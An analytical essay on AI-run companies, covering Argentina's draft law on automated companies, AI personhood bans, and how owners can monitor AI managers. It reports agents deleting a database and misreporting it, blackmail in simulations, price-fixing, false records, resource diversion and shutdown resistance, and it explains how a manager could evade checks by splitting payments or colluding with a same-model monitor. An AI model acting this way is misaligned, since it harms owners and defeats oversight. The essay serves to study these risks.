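Argentina's government wants the law to explicitly recognize companies run by AI. On 29 May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to replace the general companies law in force since 1972. President Javier Milei and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, promoted the bill in the Financial Times on 4 June. It then stalled in the Senate until August, when the governing party revived the committee debate, according to Ybarra (2026) in *Senado*. On 27 September, Pessarini reported in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»* that committees were still discussing it.

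Argentina's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026) requires a company to have one or more persons as members (Article 1). It limits what those members can lose to the contributions they promised, even if the company owes wages or taxes (Article 18). Press accounts of the bill disagree with each other. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) says that AI agents could own and operate a company "with no shareholders at all", but that a human would still be liable for its debts. The draft text supports neither statement as a general rule.

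The best-known provision, Article 14, creates the *Sociedad Automatizada*, or automated company, which does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. The company must declare this in its bylaws and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for any damage its AI causes. MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes the article from the bill as filed, and the wording is the same as in the draft.

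Whether a company qualifies under Article 14 depends on who does the work, not on who makes the decisions. Andon Market would not qualify, because human shop assistants work under its AI manager. A company with no staff might qualify even if its founder regularly chose its strategy.

The bill's other new form is a company modelled on the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. A DAO runs on a protocol, a set of rules in computer code, usually recorded on a blockchain, which is a ledger shared by many computers. The bill requires more named humans for this form than for the automated company. Under Article 260, only humans may manage it, and their names go on the public register. The founding document must identify the promoter who sets the company up and explain how the protocol will admit only identified members. If a later change to the protocol removes that check, the company dissolves.

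Reports that a human must answer for the company's debts probably stem from the liability of the promoter, the person who sets the company up. The promoter is liable for obligations the company takes on while it is being formed, but registration ends that liability. After that, humans are liable for the company's debts only in particular circumstances.

| Person | Personal liability under the Argentine bill |
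|---|---|
| Ordinary member of a registered company | None beyond the promised contribution |
| Hidden member, or someone who lends their name to one | Unlimited, after the company's own assets |
| Member or controller who uses the company to break the law | Possible, if a court sets the company's separate personality aside |
| Promoter of a DAO | Only until registration |
| Administrator of a DAO | For deliberate harm, abuse of powers or breaches of the law |

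### Milei, Harari and the punishment of a company

Milei set out the government's case on 18 June in an official communiqué, the Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He argues that legal personality lets an organisation have a net worth and gathers its legal relationships in one place, and that if AI firms are riskier than human ones, it matters more to know which assets stand behind them. He would rather have a net worth to claim against when an AI cheats him than have no protection at all. La Nación's *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* reports that Sturzenegger also told senators that an AI company backs its obligations with its assets, as an ordinary corporation does.

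The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who answered Milei and Sturzenegger in the Financial Times, objects that there would be nobody to punish. He expects an AI to behave recklessly because it cannot go to prison, and he thinks it would be unusually good at finding loopholes. According to La Nación's *Empresas sin humanos*, he compares legal personality to a master key that would open financial, military and political systems to entities without direct human responsibility. Milei and Sturzenegger had compared their plan to the companies of seventeenth-century Holland. Harari replied that the Dutch East India Company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire.

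La Nación suggests that Milei and Harari use "legal personality" in different senses. Milei means a legal entity that can hold contracts and debts, while Harari means a status that society might be unable to take back once AI becomes more capable. The distinction is useful but does not settle the dispute, because an AI that controlled such an entity could gain much of the power that worries Harari without having any rights of its own.

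Milei replies to the punishment argument by saying that Harari contradicts himself, because Harari also wrote that bankruptcy would be like death for an AI, which would do anything to avoid it. If that is true, Milei argues, an AI has more to lose than a human executive, who risks only prison, so it should stay strictly within the law. He adds that humans exploit loopholes too, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after the energy trader Enron collapsed. On Jayakarta, he points out that the Dutch state had given the East India Company an army and the power to sign treaties, whereas a court could dissolve an Argentine company or seize its assets.

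The reply about the East India Company is persuasive, because a company that prepares tax returns has no army. The reply about bankruptcy is weaker. A manager that would do anything to keep its company in business has reason to obey the law if it expects to be caught breaking it, but otherwise it has reason to hide losses. In Andon Labs' simulations, the risk of punishment deterred Claude Opus 4.8 from price-fixing only some of the time. Bankruptcy also ends the company without shutting down the AI, so the same model could be running another company the next day.

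The pool of assets protects victims only if it is large enough. Suppose an automated company holds $10,000 and can take a job that will earn its owners $50,000 but has a 10% chance of causing $1 million of damage after they have withdrawn the $50,000. The expected damage is $100,000, twice what the job earns, so nobody should do it. But the owners can lose only the $10,000 left in the company, so their expected loss is $1,000 and the job looks excellent to them. If the damage happens, the victims recover 1% of their losses.

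Human-run companies can make the same calculation, but their managers may refuse because they could face prosecution or lose their careers. Neither deterrent applies to an AI manager. Article 14 has no substitute for that restraint, such as a minimum level of assets or mandatory insurance. Sturzenegger's proposal draws on an academic paper by Emiliano Kargieman, the head of the satellite company Satellogic. Pessarini notes that Kargieman's version included insurance, an off switch and a human committee that shared liability for the company's debts. The bill specifies none of these. In the example, a fair premium for $1 million of cover would be $100,000, which no owner would pay to earn $50,000.

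Owners can still be held liable in some cases. Critics whom Pessarini interviewed doubt that anyone could prove malice when an algorithm has no will. Article 3 partly addresses this problem by letting a court hold members or controllers liable for using a company to break the law, without proof that they meant to defraud or harm anyone. However, courts are to use this power sparingly and case by case. Under Article 17, a court must dissolve a company whose main business has become criminal, but members who can show good faith keep their limited liability. An owner who never looked at what the AI was doing might find it easier to show good faith than one who read its reports every week.

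La Nación reports that Martín Soria, an opposition senator for Río Negro, asked what the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, would think of the plan, and how companies without workers would contribute to the country's development. *Resolución Nº 14*, from the provincial Senado de Corrientes, concerns the powers of the provinces, including their powers over company registers. A rival bill in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados), the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also allows automated companies and DAOs but adds rules on human responsibility and on identifying the real owners. The two bills differ mainly on who is responsible for companies without staff.

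### American bans on AI personhood

Several American states have moved to deny AI legal personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota amended its general definition of a "person" in 2023 to exclude the same things. In 2024, Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, animals, bodies of water, plants and much else. Tennessee legislators took up a similar exclusion in 2025. The Idaho, North Dakota and Utah laws do not deal specifically with who may run a company.

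Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient, deny them personhood, and stop them from owning property or marrying. It would also bar an AI from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company, or in a similar role. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, took a similar position in the Argentine debate. The Next Web reports that he thinks AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

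Bans on AI personhood would have little effect on the companies that Bayern described, because his program only controls an LLC, which remains a legal person in all of these states. North Dakota's definition, for example, still includes organisations. The bans do prevent judges from deciding that an AI can own things directly, but few courts were likely to do so. A bar on AI managers would matter more, because a judge could then refuse to enforce an operating agreement that put a program in charge. Even then, an LLC formed in another state might be able to do business there under its home state's rules, as LoPucki feared.

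### A human name on the form

If Ohio's bill became law, someone who wanted an AI to run a label firm could form an LLC as its only member and manager, open a bank account and pass the bank's identity check. The owner could then give the AI the passwords and have it choose customers, set prices and trade, while signing any documents that needed a signature. Because the AI would hold no office, the bill could apply only if a court treated what the AI did as serving in "a similar role". The owner could reply that the AI was a tool, like the spreadsheets other managers use.

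She would not necessarily be breaching her duties either. Fagan thinks that once software outperforms human specialists, a director may be able to meet her duty to monitor the company by checking little more than whether the software is up to date. Katja Langenbucher, whom Fagan cites, argues instead that a board which delegates decisions to AI must keep some discretion to overrule it. But a director can have that discretion and never use it, which an outsider would find hard to detect.

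A ban of this kind therefore would not stop an AI from running a firm, but it would ensure that there was a human to sue, question or prosecute. The owner could also change the passwords at any time, and the AI could not go to court to regain access because it would have no legal right to the account. This would help only if she noticed the need in time, which is a matter of practical control.

A human who fronts for somebody else, or who is paid $200 a month to sign, offers less protection. Articles 20 and 21 of Argentina's bill ban hidden members and people who lend them their names, and make both liable without limit. A court could apply this to someone who holds shares on an AI's behalf, which would expose her to all of the company's debts. But the rule is written for hidden members who are persons, and an AI is not a person in Argentine law. If the court decided that she was therefore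 not hiding anyone, she would be the owner and keep her limited liability.

### What ownership registers reveal

Beneficial ownership laws are meant to identify the human beings who ultimately own or control a company, whatever names appear on its shares. The US Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021, required companies to tell the Treasury about anyone who held at least 25% of the ownership or exercised substantial control. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which left only foreign companies registered to do business there. The exemption covers the Columbus label firm, and it would also cover a Delaware LLC whose last member had withdrawn.

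Britain requires more of its companies, which must name the people who hold more than 25% of the shares or votes or who otherwise have significant influence or control. Anyone can search the register for free. Since November 2025, directors and controllers have had to start verifying their identities, which makes it harder to invent an owner. But five people who each hold 20% all fall below the threshold, and their company can report that it has no registrable controller. In the European Union, the Court of Justice ended general public access to ownership registers in 2022 on privacy grounds, so outsiders usually have to show a legitimate interest.

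The draft law from Argentina's Poder Ejecutivo Nacional would make the company file public and free to consult, and a new company would have to publish its members' names. That duty does not cover later changes of membership, so a founder could sell her shares the next month without a new notice. The public file also excludes accounts and other financial information. A supplier could learn from it who founded an automated company but not whether the company had any money, although Milei's case for such companies depends on people being able to claim against their assets.

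None of these registers has a place to list an AI. The American and British rules define a controller as a human being, so a company that an AI runs from day to day reports either its human owner or nobody. Customers would learn more from the word "Automatizada" in an Argentine company's name than from the American or British register, but only that the company works without staff. To find out who makes the company's decisions, an investigator would need the operating agreement and the bank's list of people and programs that can move money, and companies do not have to publish either.

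## How control can pass from the owners to the AI manager

An AI manager can end up making every decision that matters in a firm without being a legal person or owning any shares. Shareholders in large American companies lost control to their human managers a century ago, even though they kept all their legal rights. An owner who can shut out her AI manager still has to know when to do it and how to keep the business running afterwards.

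### Shareholders who could only sign

Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, distinguished between owning, controlling and managing a business, which people often treat as one thing. An owner has an interest in the business, meaning that they expect to benefit from it. Whoever controls the business holds the main powers over it, and a manager acts to run it. When a child inherits a factory, for example, the child owns it and a guardian controls it. In a company, Means considered control to lie with whoever could actually choose the board of directors.

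Henry Ford and his family owned all of the Ford Motor Company, so he could both control and manage it. At the Pennsylvania Railroad, the largest shareholder in 1929 held about a third of 1% of the shares, and the twenty largest together held 2.7%. A shareholder who disliked the directors could skip the annual meeting, attend and cast a handful of the 11.5 million votes, or sign a proxy, a form that gave the vote to a committee. The managers chose the committee, so in effect they could choose their own successors. The closest parallel Gardiner Means could find was the Catholic Church, where the pope selects the cardinals who select his successor.

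Owners sometimes won a fight for control. John D. Rockefeller Jr. held 14.5% of the voting shares in Standard Oil of Indiana when he asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign. Stewart refused and denied him the use of the company's proxy machinery. Rockefeller wrote to the other shareholders at considerable expense, hired eminent lawyers and won with 59% of all the votes. Means wondered whether anyone with less money and prestige could have done it.

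Means and the lawyer Adolf Berle made the argument famous in a book the following year. Later papers questioned how well it describes American companies. Cheffins and Bank surveyed the historical work in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (2009) and found a more varied picture, but they still consider the separation of ownership and control an appropriate reference point.

Ownership separated from control at the Pennsylvania Railroad because the shares were scattered. The sole owner of a label firm does not have that problem, because she holds every vote. But if she cannot tell a good decision from a bad one, she will tend to approve whatever her manager proposes. She can then become a "rubber stamp", the term Means used for the shareholder in a company under management control.

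### What it costs to keep a manager honest

Adam Smith complained in 1776 that company directors were "managers rather of other people's money than of their own" and watched over it less carefully than owners would. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, quote the complaint and divide the resulting agency cost into three parts. The owner spends money on monitoring the manager. The manager may spend money on bonding, which guarantees that he will not harm her or that she will be compensated if he does. The residual loss is whatever she still loses despite the monitoring and bonding.

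Suppose the owner of the hardware shop pays an accountant €2,000 a year to check the books. Her manager pays €500 for an insurance policy that would repay her if he stole, and he still overpays his cousin by €3,000. The agency cost is the total, €5,500. More checking is worthwhile only while each extra euro spent on it saves her more than a euro, so a sensible owner tolerates some diversion.

Jensen and Meckling count budget limits and operating rules as monitoring too. These also work well on an AI manager, because a payment cap that the bank enforces holds whatever the manager is trying to do. Bonding works badly, since an AI has no savings to deposit and no career to lose. Its developer could offer a guarantee, but that would make the developer careful without giving the AI anything to lose.

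Large companies have survived even though the people who run them bear little of the loss when they decide badly. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, attribute this partly to the way companies divide up decisions. Some people propose decisions and carry them out, while others approve them beforehand and check the results afterwards. A small business can leave all these steps to one person, because that person usually owns the business and bears the loss from bad decisions.

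An AI-run label firm with one owner and no staff can have the problems of a large company, even though it hardly seems to need a board or an auditor. Its manager bears none of the losses, and Fama and Jensen expect a company in that situation to have someone other than the manager approve and check decisions.

### Why an AI manager is harder to check

Suppose the label firm's AI manager makes 5,000 decisions a day about quotes, refunds, purchases and whether to accept translations. A person who spends three minutes on each can check 160 in an eight-hour day, or about 3%. Checking all of them would take 32 people. The firm sells 3,000 labels a day, so if each checker costs $190 a day, checking every decision adds about $2 to the cost of a label, or two fifths of the $5 that the firm saved by automating.

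An owner could choose to check only the AI manager's large decisions. This works if the harm comes from large ones, such as signing a three-year lease. It would not catch a manager that bought computing capacity for itself in hundreds of small orders.

Even when owners approve a decision, they may give it very little thought. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which someone taps "Yes" when an AI assistant offers to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other AI systems. Twenty minutes later, the home's smart speaker offers the technical details, and the user declines. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been running through a defence contractor's network. Arbel and colleagues observe that most software engineers already work in a similar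 way. Although they could review each step an agent takes, in practice they let it finish and intervene only if they dislike the result.

The owner also learns about the business mainly from the manager. A human manager writes his own reports too, but the owner of a shop can visit it, talk to the clerk or notice that the stockroom is half empty. The owner of a firm without staff or premises can do none of these things. Some of the agents in Andon Labs' trials kept inaccurate records without any sign of wanting to deceive. Vendo, for example, recorded purchases it had never made, which would have misled an owner who relied on its records.

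Bank statements are better evidence than the manager's own reports because they come from someone else. They can show that $4,000 went to a cloud provider, but not whether the firm needed the capacity. Jensen and Meckling's theory is meant to explain why human managers often hire independent auditors to vouch for their accounts. One reason is that investors pay less for shares in a company whose books they cannot trust. A firm that funds its growth from retained earnings has no new investors to reassure, so its manager lacks this reason to hire an auditor.

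An owner who has no time to check the manager could use another AI to do it. If both run on the same model, the separation that Fama and Jensen describe may be only formal, because the two can share the same faults. Claudius and its AI boss, for example, were both too generous. A shared unintended goal would be worse, because the checker would further its own goal by letting the diversion pass.

Finally, the owner may find out that something is wrong and keep the manager anyway. Suppose that replacing the label firm's manager would stop sales for two weeks. At a profit of $9,000 a day, that would cost her $126,000. If she looks one year ahead, she loses less by keeping a manager that costs her up to $345 a day. The replacement might also be no better, since it might well run on the same model.

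*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a process that would make an AI manager harder to replace over time. When people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they stop training for it, and firms stop training them. After some years, an owner who wanted a human manager back might struggle to find one who knew how to do the job.

In one respect, though, software is easier to replace than a person. If the owner keeps the prices, contracts and supplier history in her own files, she can test a new model on a copy of them while the old one is still running. She could not do that with a human manager, who keeps much of what he knows about the business in his head. The owner loses this advantage if her records are in an account that only the AI manager uses.

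### How often the owner has to look

A simple calculation shows how much checking an owner needs to deter a manager that weighs gains against losses. Suppose the manager can divert something worth *b* to it. The owner catches the diversion with probability *m*, in which case the manager gains nothing and loses *L*. Its expected gain is (1 − m)b and its expected loss is mL, so the diversion does not pay when

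mL ≥ (1 − m)b

If *b* is $1,000 and the owner catches 2% of diversions, *L* has to be at least $49,000. Rearranging the condition gives *m* ≥ *b*/(*b* + *L*), so if the most she can make the manager lose is $10,000, she has to catch about 9% of diversions.

| Share of $1,000 diversions the owner catches | Loss needed to deter the manager |
|---|---|
| 2% | $49,000 |
| About 9% | $10,000 |
| 20% | $4,000 |
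| 50% | $1,000 |
| 90% | $111 |

The label firm's only checker reviews 3.2% of decisions. Even if he recognises every diversion he sees, the manager must stand to lose $30,250 if caught to be deterred. If the firm grows tenfold and still employs one checker, the required loss rises to more than $311,000. An owner's control therefore weakens as the firm grows unless she spends more on checking.

The amounts in the right-hand column are also what the owner should expect to lose before she first catches a manager that ignores penalties and keeps diverting $1,000 at a time. At a 2% detection rate, 49 diversions go unnoticed on average, which costs her $49,000. Raising the rate to 20% cuts the expected loss to $4,000, so checking helps the owner even when it doesn't deter the manager.

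How the owner checks payments matters as much as how often she checks. If she looks only at payments above $500, a manager that learns this can take $499 any number of times, and *m* is zero for those payments. Random checks make it riskier to split a theft into small payments. If each payment has a 2% chance of being checked, splitting $1,000 into a hundred payments of $10 raises the chance that the owner catches at least one from 2% to 87%.

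Adding checkers helps only if they miss different things. Suppose each of three AI checkers catches half of all diversions. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss a diversion one time in eight, and the prospect of losing $143 if caught is enough to deter the manager from diverting $1,000. If the three are copies of one model and always miss the same diversions, the extra two add nothing, and the manager must stand to lose $1,000.

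### When a penalty means nothing to the manager

It is hard to find anything that could serve as *L* for an AI manager. A fine on the company falls on the owner, and switching the AI off is a loss to it only if this would frustrate one of its aims.

Arbel and colleagues still think penalties can influence AI agents. They point out that agents already adjust to costs and obstacles, for example by moving a job to the cloud when their hardware is too slow. On this view, a penalty works if it hinders the agent's goals and the agent learns about it. The agent need not be conscious or respect the law.

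Garra's pricing experiment partly supports them. Collusion almost disappeared once the simulation deducted expected damages from the agents' profits. But those agents had been instructed to maximise profit. If training had accidentally given a manager the goal of acquiring computing capacity, a fine on the firm's profits would matter to it only insofar as the fine reduced its computing budget. The owner would have to know about that goal to choose an effective penalty, and an owner who knew about it would do better to replace the manager.

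The penalty must also fall on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose that people always blame Anna for what either twin does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, she has no reason to behave. If the twins want the same thing and don't mind which of them gets it, Anna will confess to Betty's misdeeds so that Betty can carry on. An owner who deletes one copy of an AI manager could face the same difficulty, since the other copies may keep pursuing the same aim.

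An AI manager may do some things without weighing gains against losses. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned rewards, and a model may keep behaving that way even in a firm where doing so no longer benefits it. In that case, neither *b* nor *L* affects what it does. This can also help the owner. In Andon Labs' simulations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave ethical reasons for turning down price-fixing deals. A manager that refuses on principle needs no penalty to deter it, so the formula would overstate how much checking it requires.

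Retraining the model on the diversions the owner has caught could teach it to stop diverting money, but it could instead teach the model to avoid only the kinds she catches, which would lower *m* without her noticing. The owner also can't impose any penalty if the manager's first large diversion puts the money, the accounts and the passwords out of her reach.

### Where unintended goals come from

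Suppose the label firm's owner tells her AI manager to keep complaints below 1% of orders. The manager makes the complaint form hard to find, and complaints fall. The owner wanted satisfied customers, but the manager is pursuing fewer recorded complaints, an aim she would not approve if she understood it. A badly stated objective is the easiest source of unintended goals to deal with, since the owner can rewrite it once she sees the problem.

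Goals that a model acquires in training are harder to remove. Developers reward some responses and penalise others, and the model generalises from them. Arbel and colleagues compare the model to a puppy that is scolded for urinating in the living room and concludes that the bedroom is allowed. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, which teaches them to keep trying different approaches until they succeed. Arbel and colleagues suspect that this makes models both able and inclined to pursue goals. An owner's instruction is then only one influence on the agent, along with its training, the developer's instructions, its stored memories and its situation.

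Whatever its task, an AI manager can almost never finish its work if somebody switches it off, and it will not achieve its current goals if somebody changes them. A model trained only to finish its work might therefore come to resist being switched off or having its goals changed. Rewording the instruction would not remove this tendency, and the same model would have it at every other firm that rents it.

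An AI manager can also serve an unintended goal because someone has taken control of it. The journalist who forged board minutes for the Wall Street Journal's vending machine, and got it to give everything away, was an outsider to the business. An insider could do more damage. If a label firm has three partners and only one can edit the manager's instructions, he could tell it to send the best orders to another company he owns and leave them out of its reports. The owners as a group would then have lost control to one partner, not to the AI. He would need only a password, whereas the Van Sweringen brothers, whom Means describes, needed a chain of holding companies to control railways worth more than $2 billion with less than $20 million of their own.

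All three causes can look alike in the accounts, because in each case money goes somewhere it shouldn't. To tell them apart, the owner could run a fresh copy of the same model with the original instructions and the same records. If the diversion stops, somebody may have tampered with the manager, or something in its stored notes may have changed its behaviour. If the diversion continues, she could try rewording the objective. If that changes nothing, the model itself is the most likely cause.

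### Agents that overstepped their authority

By 2025, agents had gone beyond their instructions in both real and simulated work. Arbel and colleagues cite a coding agent that deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, then wrongly claimed that the data was unrecoverable. In simulations where a model's goals conflicted, leading models sometimes attempted blackmail or leaked sensitive information. Agents trained to trade shares developed a "pump and dump" scheme (pushing up a price to sell at the top) without being told to.

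The business trials add milder cases, such as Claudius's attempt to hire a guard in 2025 and the cartels in the 2026 simulations.

These cases show that agents sometimes overstep, but not how often. Researchers built the blackmail scenarios to provoke a conflict, so the results are weak evidence of how agents behave in an ordinary week of running a shop. Not every case involves an unintended goal, either. Deleting the database served no aim that anyone has identified, and it may have been a blunder followed by a false report. Still, the agent made a change the owner had forbidden and then gave the owner a wrong account of it, and monitoring is supposed to prevent both.

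### Why owners might delegate anyway

An owner who takes these risks seriously could employ the 32 human checkers, but whether she can afford them depends on her competitors. In the label market with four automated firms, each firm has a marginal cost of $5, charges $8 and makes a daily profit of $9,000. If just one firm pays $2 a label for checking, the price rises only to $8.40. That firm's sales fall from 3,000 labels a day to 1,400 and its daily profit falls to $1,960, while each of its rivals makes $11,560.

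Dismissing the checkers would bring her profit back to $9,000, so she should keep them only if an unchecked manager would cost her more than about $7,000 a day. Without them, she would also be less likely to find out how much the manager is costing her. She would be under less pressure to dismiss them if customers would pay extra for labels that people had checked, as they might for medicines.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure across the economy. Firms that insist on close human oversight would lose business to firms that hand decisions to AI. Employment rules add to this pressure, because employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards for human workers, but face few equivalent costs for AI. People's influence over the whole economy could decline even if each AI system did what its owner asked.

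The argument is that the economy has served people reasonably well so far because firms have needed them as workers and customers. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. This gives people some power over what firms do, because they can strike, refuse to work for a harmful industry or buy from somebody else. If AI does the work, wages stop being the main way money reaches households, and all of these forms of influence weaken.

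Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. People might stay well off, living on dividends or government payments, while making fewer and fewer of the economy's decisions. Or AI-run firms might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, leaving some unable to afford necessities in an apparently rich economy. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this.

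In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a related path. He worried that AI would become good at producing whatever people can measure, which is often different from what they want. In his scenario, investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money for purposes they care about, but eventually their advisers only manipulate them into believing the money has had an effect. These investors resemble the shareholders Means wrote about, except that they don't know they have lost control.

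Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, published a scenario in 2021 in which competition drives the loss of control. Companies first adopt software that advises managers, and then let it manage. The most automated companies negotiate and deliver fastest, so they trade mainly with one another and eventually form what Critch calls a "production web" that can supply itself with materials and power. By the time people are sure that the web is not serving their interests, they depend on it too heavily to shut it down. Better reports would not help an owner keep control in this scenario, because a company that slowed down to give her time to think would lose its business to others.

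Neither scenario is based on measurements, and the result in the label example depends heavily on the price of checking. Caution is ruinous for a firm acting alone at $2 a label, but would hardly matter at a few cents.

### Who could push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks people would notice that they were losing influence, argue about it and organise against it. Their beliefs alone can change what happens. A sound bank can fail because depositors think it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, suppliers could refuse credit to a firm because they had heard that its owner no longer controlled it. Jedlička borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

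Jedlička has a point about conflict, which Kulveit and colleagues say little about. They do consider whether governments, culture and markets could correct one another, but answer that such influence can do harm as easily as good. Their example is the tobacco industry, which used its money to sway both the law and public attitudes for decades. Jedlička makes resistance seem likely but doesn't show that it would succeed. In his own history of weapons, which goes from muzzle-loading guns to the atomic bomb within about a century, people mostly went ahead with the new technology.

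Another reply is that competition would remove the worst AI managers without any help from the owners. Shareholders gave up control of the large companies that Means studied, and this kind of company survived. According to Fama and Jensen, the organisations that last are those that deliver what customers want at the lowest price while covering their costs. A firm whose AI manager wasted a great deal of money would fail that test. But competition would not remove a manager that diverted less money to its own uses than prevention would cost, and that could still be a good deal of money.

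AI also makes checking cheaper. If an AI checker could read every one of the label firm's decisions for 20 cents a label instead of $2, a cautious firm acting alone would earn about $8,070 a day, $930 less than if it checked nothing. Checking would then pay for itself if it prevented losses of $930 a day, whereas human checkers would have to prevent about $7,000 a day. Benedict suggests that regulators could also use AI to watch automated organisations in real time and raise an alarm when one behaves abnormally.

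The owner would still need a checker that fails in different ways from the manager. She could choose a model from another developer, give it records directly from the bank and the suppliers, and prevent the manager from sending it messages. She would also have to test it now and then by staging diversions herself, since the checker could read every record and still fail to recognise a diversion.

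Investors and rival firms could use the same tools. Means describes how shareholders removed the managers of the Childs restaurant chain, who, according to their critics, had become unpopular by trying to turn customers into vegetarians. Today an investor could use software to search the accounts of hundreds of companies for unusually heavy spending on computing, then offer to buy those companies. This works only if the accounts are public and the shares are for sale, and a label firm with a single owner may meet neither condition.

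Customers' agents could compare prices and test samples of every delivery, so they would quickly notice if the manager let quality slip. But they would not see where the profit went. A manager that delivers good labels at $8 each would pass any test a customer could set and still have a $3 margin on each label to spend.

Competition narrows that margin. If the price fell to the $5 marginal cost, a firm whose manager diverted 10 cents a label would lose money, and a rival whose manager diverted nothing would take its customers. But this protection fails if every firm rents the same model and that model diverts 10 cents a label at all of them. The price would then settle at $5.10 and customers would pay for the diversion. Owners would have no reason to suspect it, because no firm would look worse than its rivals.

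## What an AI manager can do with the firm's revenue

A manager that diverts 10 cents a label from a firm selling 3,000 labels a day takes $109,500 a year. A human manager might spend that on a house, but an AI manager does not need somewhere to live, so the firm's money matters to the AI only as a means of doing other things.

### Why money helps with almost any goal

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would have reason to acquire resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form, the instrumental convergence thesis. He wrote that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because these improve their chances of reaching a wide range of final goals. His examples, listed in *The Veto Variable* (2026), include staying in operation, keeping one's present goals and acquiring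 resources. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that even an AI that only calculates digits of π would have a reason to want more resources, because it could then calculate more digits.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) compares gaining resources with a mathematical result about information. An agent that chooses whatever it expects to serve its goals best can't expect to do worse by receiving free information, since it can ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power are similar, because an agent can leave them unused. In a firm, though, an AI manager can rarely get extra money without effort or risk. It may have to disguise an invoice, and the owner may find out and replace the manager.

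Arbel and colleagues apply the idea to companies in what they call the resource constraint thesis. An AI that runs a vending machine and an AI that looks for new drugs both need things they do not yet have, including rights such as licences. Computing power is a special case because an AI cannot run without it, and with more of it the AI can run more copies of itself and reason for longer. Extra food, by contrast, improves a person's thinking only up to a point. The argument assumes only that the AI recognises it will fail at its task if the resources run out, not that it fears anything.

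The thesis also implies that whoever controls an AI manager's budget has power over it. Arbel and colleagues use it to defend the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a proposed legal entity that identified humans own and AIs run. If an A-corp caused harm, a court could take its money, leaving its AI managers with less to pursue their goals. But an AI manager with a large reserve is harder to influence. If the reserve can fund it for five years, an owner has little influence over it by cutting off its budget.

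Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that money would help most agents reach their goals with the claim that they will pursue it at the expense of everything else. The second claim does not follow from the first. Thorstad could use more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI manager with similar scruples would accept a profitable order but would not take money from the owner's account.

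Thorstad disputes the claim that AI agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, which needs much stronger evidence than the usefulness of money. It takes much less evidence to suggest that an AI manager might divert some of a label firm's computing budget, because the manager would only have to bend a rule for a modest gain, as people sometimes do. Thorstad also accepts that some misaligned goals may arise and escape detection.

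One of his examples shows how an AI could come to value money for its own sake. Researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and it also learned to collect keys. When they put it in a place with many keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. An AI trained on simulated businesses, where a higher bank balance always earned a better score, might learn to collect money in the same way. Thorstad doubts that a modern language model would make such a crude mistake, because the model can explain why it is a mistake. That is only mildly reassuring, since Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and still considered it.

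### Where a dollar of revenue goes

The label firm takes in $24,000 a day when it sells 3,000 labels at $8 each. Suppose it has a bank loan and pays 20% tax on its profit, and the owner draws half of what is left.

| Use of each dollar of revenue | Cents | Who decides the amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI translation | 12.5 | The manager, at the supplier's price |
| Other operating costs | 50 | The manager |
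| Interest on the loan | 2.5 | The loan contract |
| Tax | 7 | The state |
| Payment to the owner | 14 | The owner |
| Retained earnings | 14 | The owner decides how much to leave, the manager how to spend it |

The firm pays its lenders and the tax office before its owner, and company law generally forbids her to take money that the firm needs to pay its debts. The AI manager decides how to spend 76.5 cents of each dollar of revenue. Less than a fifth of that is profit the owner could have withdrawn. If she withdrew all the profit, the manager would still spend 62.5 cents.

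A manager that wanted money for its own aims would do better to take it from costs than from profit. A dollar booked as a business cost never appears as profit that the owner might ask for. That dollar also lowers the tax bill by 20 cents, so the owner loses only 80 cents. Diverting 1% of operating costs would give the manager $150 a day, or about $55,000 a year. An owner who looked only one year ahead might tolerate this even if she noticed, because replacing the manager would cost her more.

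### Profit that stays in the firm

Costs give the manager a steady flow of money, while retained earnings let it build up a fund. If a fund of size F earns a return r each year, and the owner takes a share d of the profit, then after t years it has grown to

F × (1 + r(1 − d))^t

A fund that starts at $100,000 and earns 20% a year grows to about $619,000 in ten years if the firm retains all the profit. If the owner takes 90% of each year's profit, the fund grows by only 2% a year and reaches about $122,000. If she takes all the profit, it stays at $100,000.

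| Share of profit paid out | Fund after ten years at a 20% return | Fund after ten years at a 5% return |
|---|---|---|
| None | $619,000 | $163,000 |
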